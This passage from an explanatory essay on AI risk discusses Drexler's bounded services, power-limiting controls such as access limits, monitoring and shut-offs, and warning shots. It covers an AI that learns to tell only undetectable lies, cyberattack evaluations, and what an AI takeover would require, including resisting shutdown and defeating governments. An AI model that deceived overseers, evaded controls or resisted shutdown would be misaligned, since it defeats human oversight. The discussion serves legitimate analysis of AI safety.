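Separate services can also form an agent when connected. Suppose one service suggests actions, another predicts their results, a third picks the action that best serves a goal, and a fourth carries it out. If someone connects the four in a loop, the system can plan even though no single service does. Drexler's proposal therefore depends on people controlling the connections between services as well as limiting each service. The proposal also does little to prevent gradual disempowerment, because bounded services could replace most workers without becoming an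 agent.

### Restricting power instead of intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that warnings about superintelligence focus on intelligence when they should focus on power, the ability to change the world, which a capable system does not automatically have. For example, a brilliant accountant can't empty a company's bank account if every large payment needs a second signature. They recommend similar limits for AI, such as giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring what it does, and building in automatic shut-offs.

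*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* makes a related criticism of how people define intelligence. If it meant the ability to get one's way, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin would be among the most intelligent people alive. Physicists might score very highly if it meant skill with abstract ideas, but they don't hold the most power.

The criticism is fair, because if intelligence is defined to include power, a superintelligence is powerful by definition. Bostrom's superpowers come close to this. An AI that outdid all of civilisation at strategy and hacking would very probably win a struggle with it, but that doesn't show such an AI is likely. Carlsmith largely avoids the problem by treating ability as one possible cause of power and asking separately what might prevent that ability from succeeding.

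Political leaders also show that power can come through other people. Trump and Xi don't personally carry out most of what they order. An AI with no authority of its own could likewise gain influence by persuading people, paying them or giving them advice they came to rely on. Limits on an AI's access to computers would not prevent this, so people would also need to limit what they let AI decide for them.

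Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to want controls, because a poorly controlled AI makes costly mistakes. This is plausible when the mistakes are frequent and visible, but less so when a system works well almost all the time and human checks slow it down. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the incentive to evade restrictions on AI grows with the value of the work the restrictions prevent. They therefore see such limits mostly as stopgaps, which would also need international agreement to work well.

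Early incidents could persuade people to tighten the limits. Carlsmith calls these "warning shots" and thinks they would help but might not be enough. Climate change, for example, is still getting worse, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about climate change in the 1980s. Developers might also correct the behaviour they noticed without correcting the goal behind it. If they penalise an AI for lying, it may learn to tell only the lies they can't detect.

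### What skill at hacking would prove

Hacking is a good test of whether an AI can have decisive skill in one area without being better than people at everything. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model completes a simulated attack on a company's network in 6% of attempts and a later model in 30%.

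Even a 30% success rate could be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. If five attempts were independent and nobody noticed the failures, the later model would succeed at least once 83% of the time, compared with 27% for the earlier one. In practice, a failed attack might alert the defenders, who could then make the next one harder.

A result like this would suggest that a machine could do serious harm without being better than people at everything. It would be much weaker evidence that the machine could take over. A simulated network may have no defenders who notice the attack and respond, and breaking into one real company would not give the AI control of the many organisations that could act against it. To take over, AIs would have to keep their computers running while people tried to shut them down, get enough money and equipment to survive without their developers, and defeat governments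 that could use force and other AIs.
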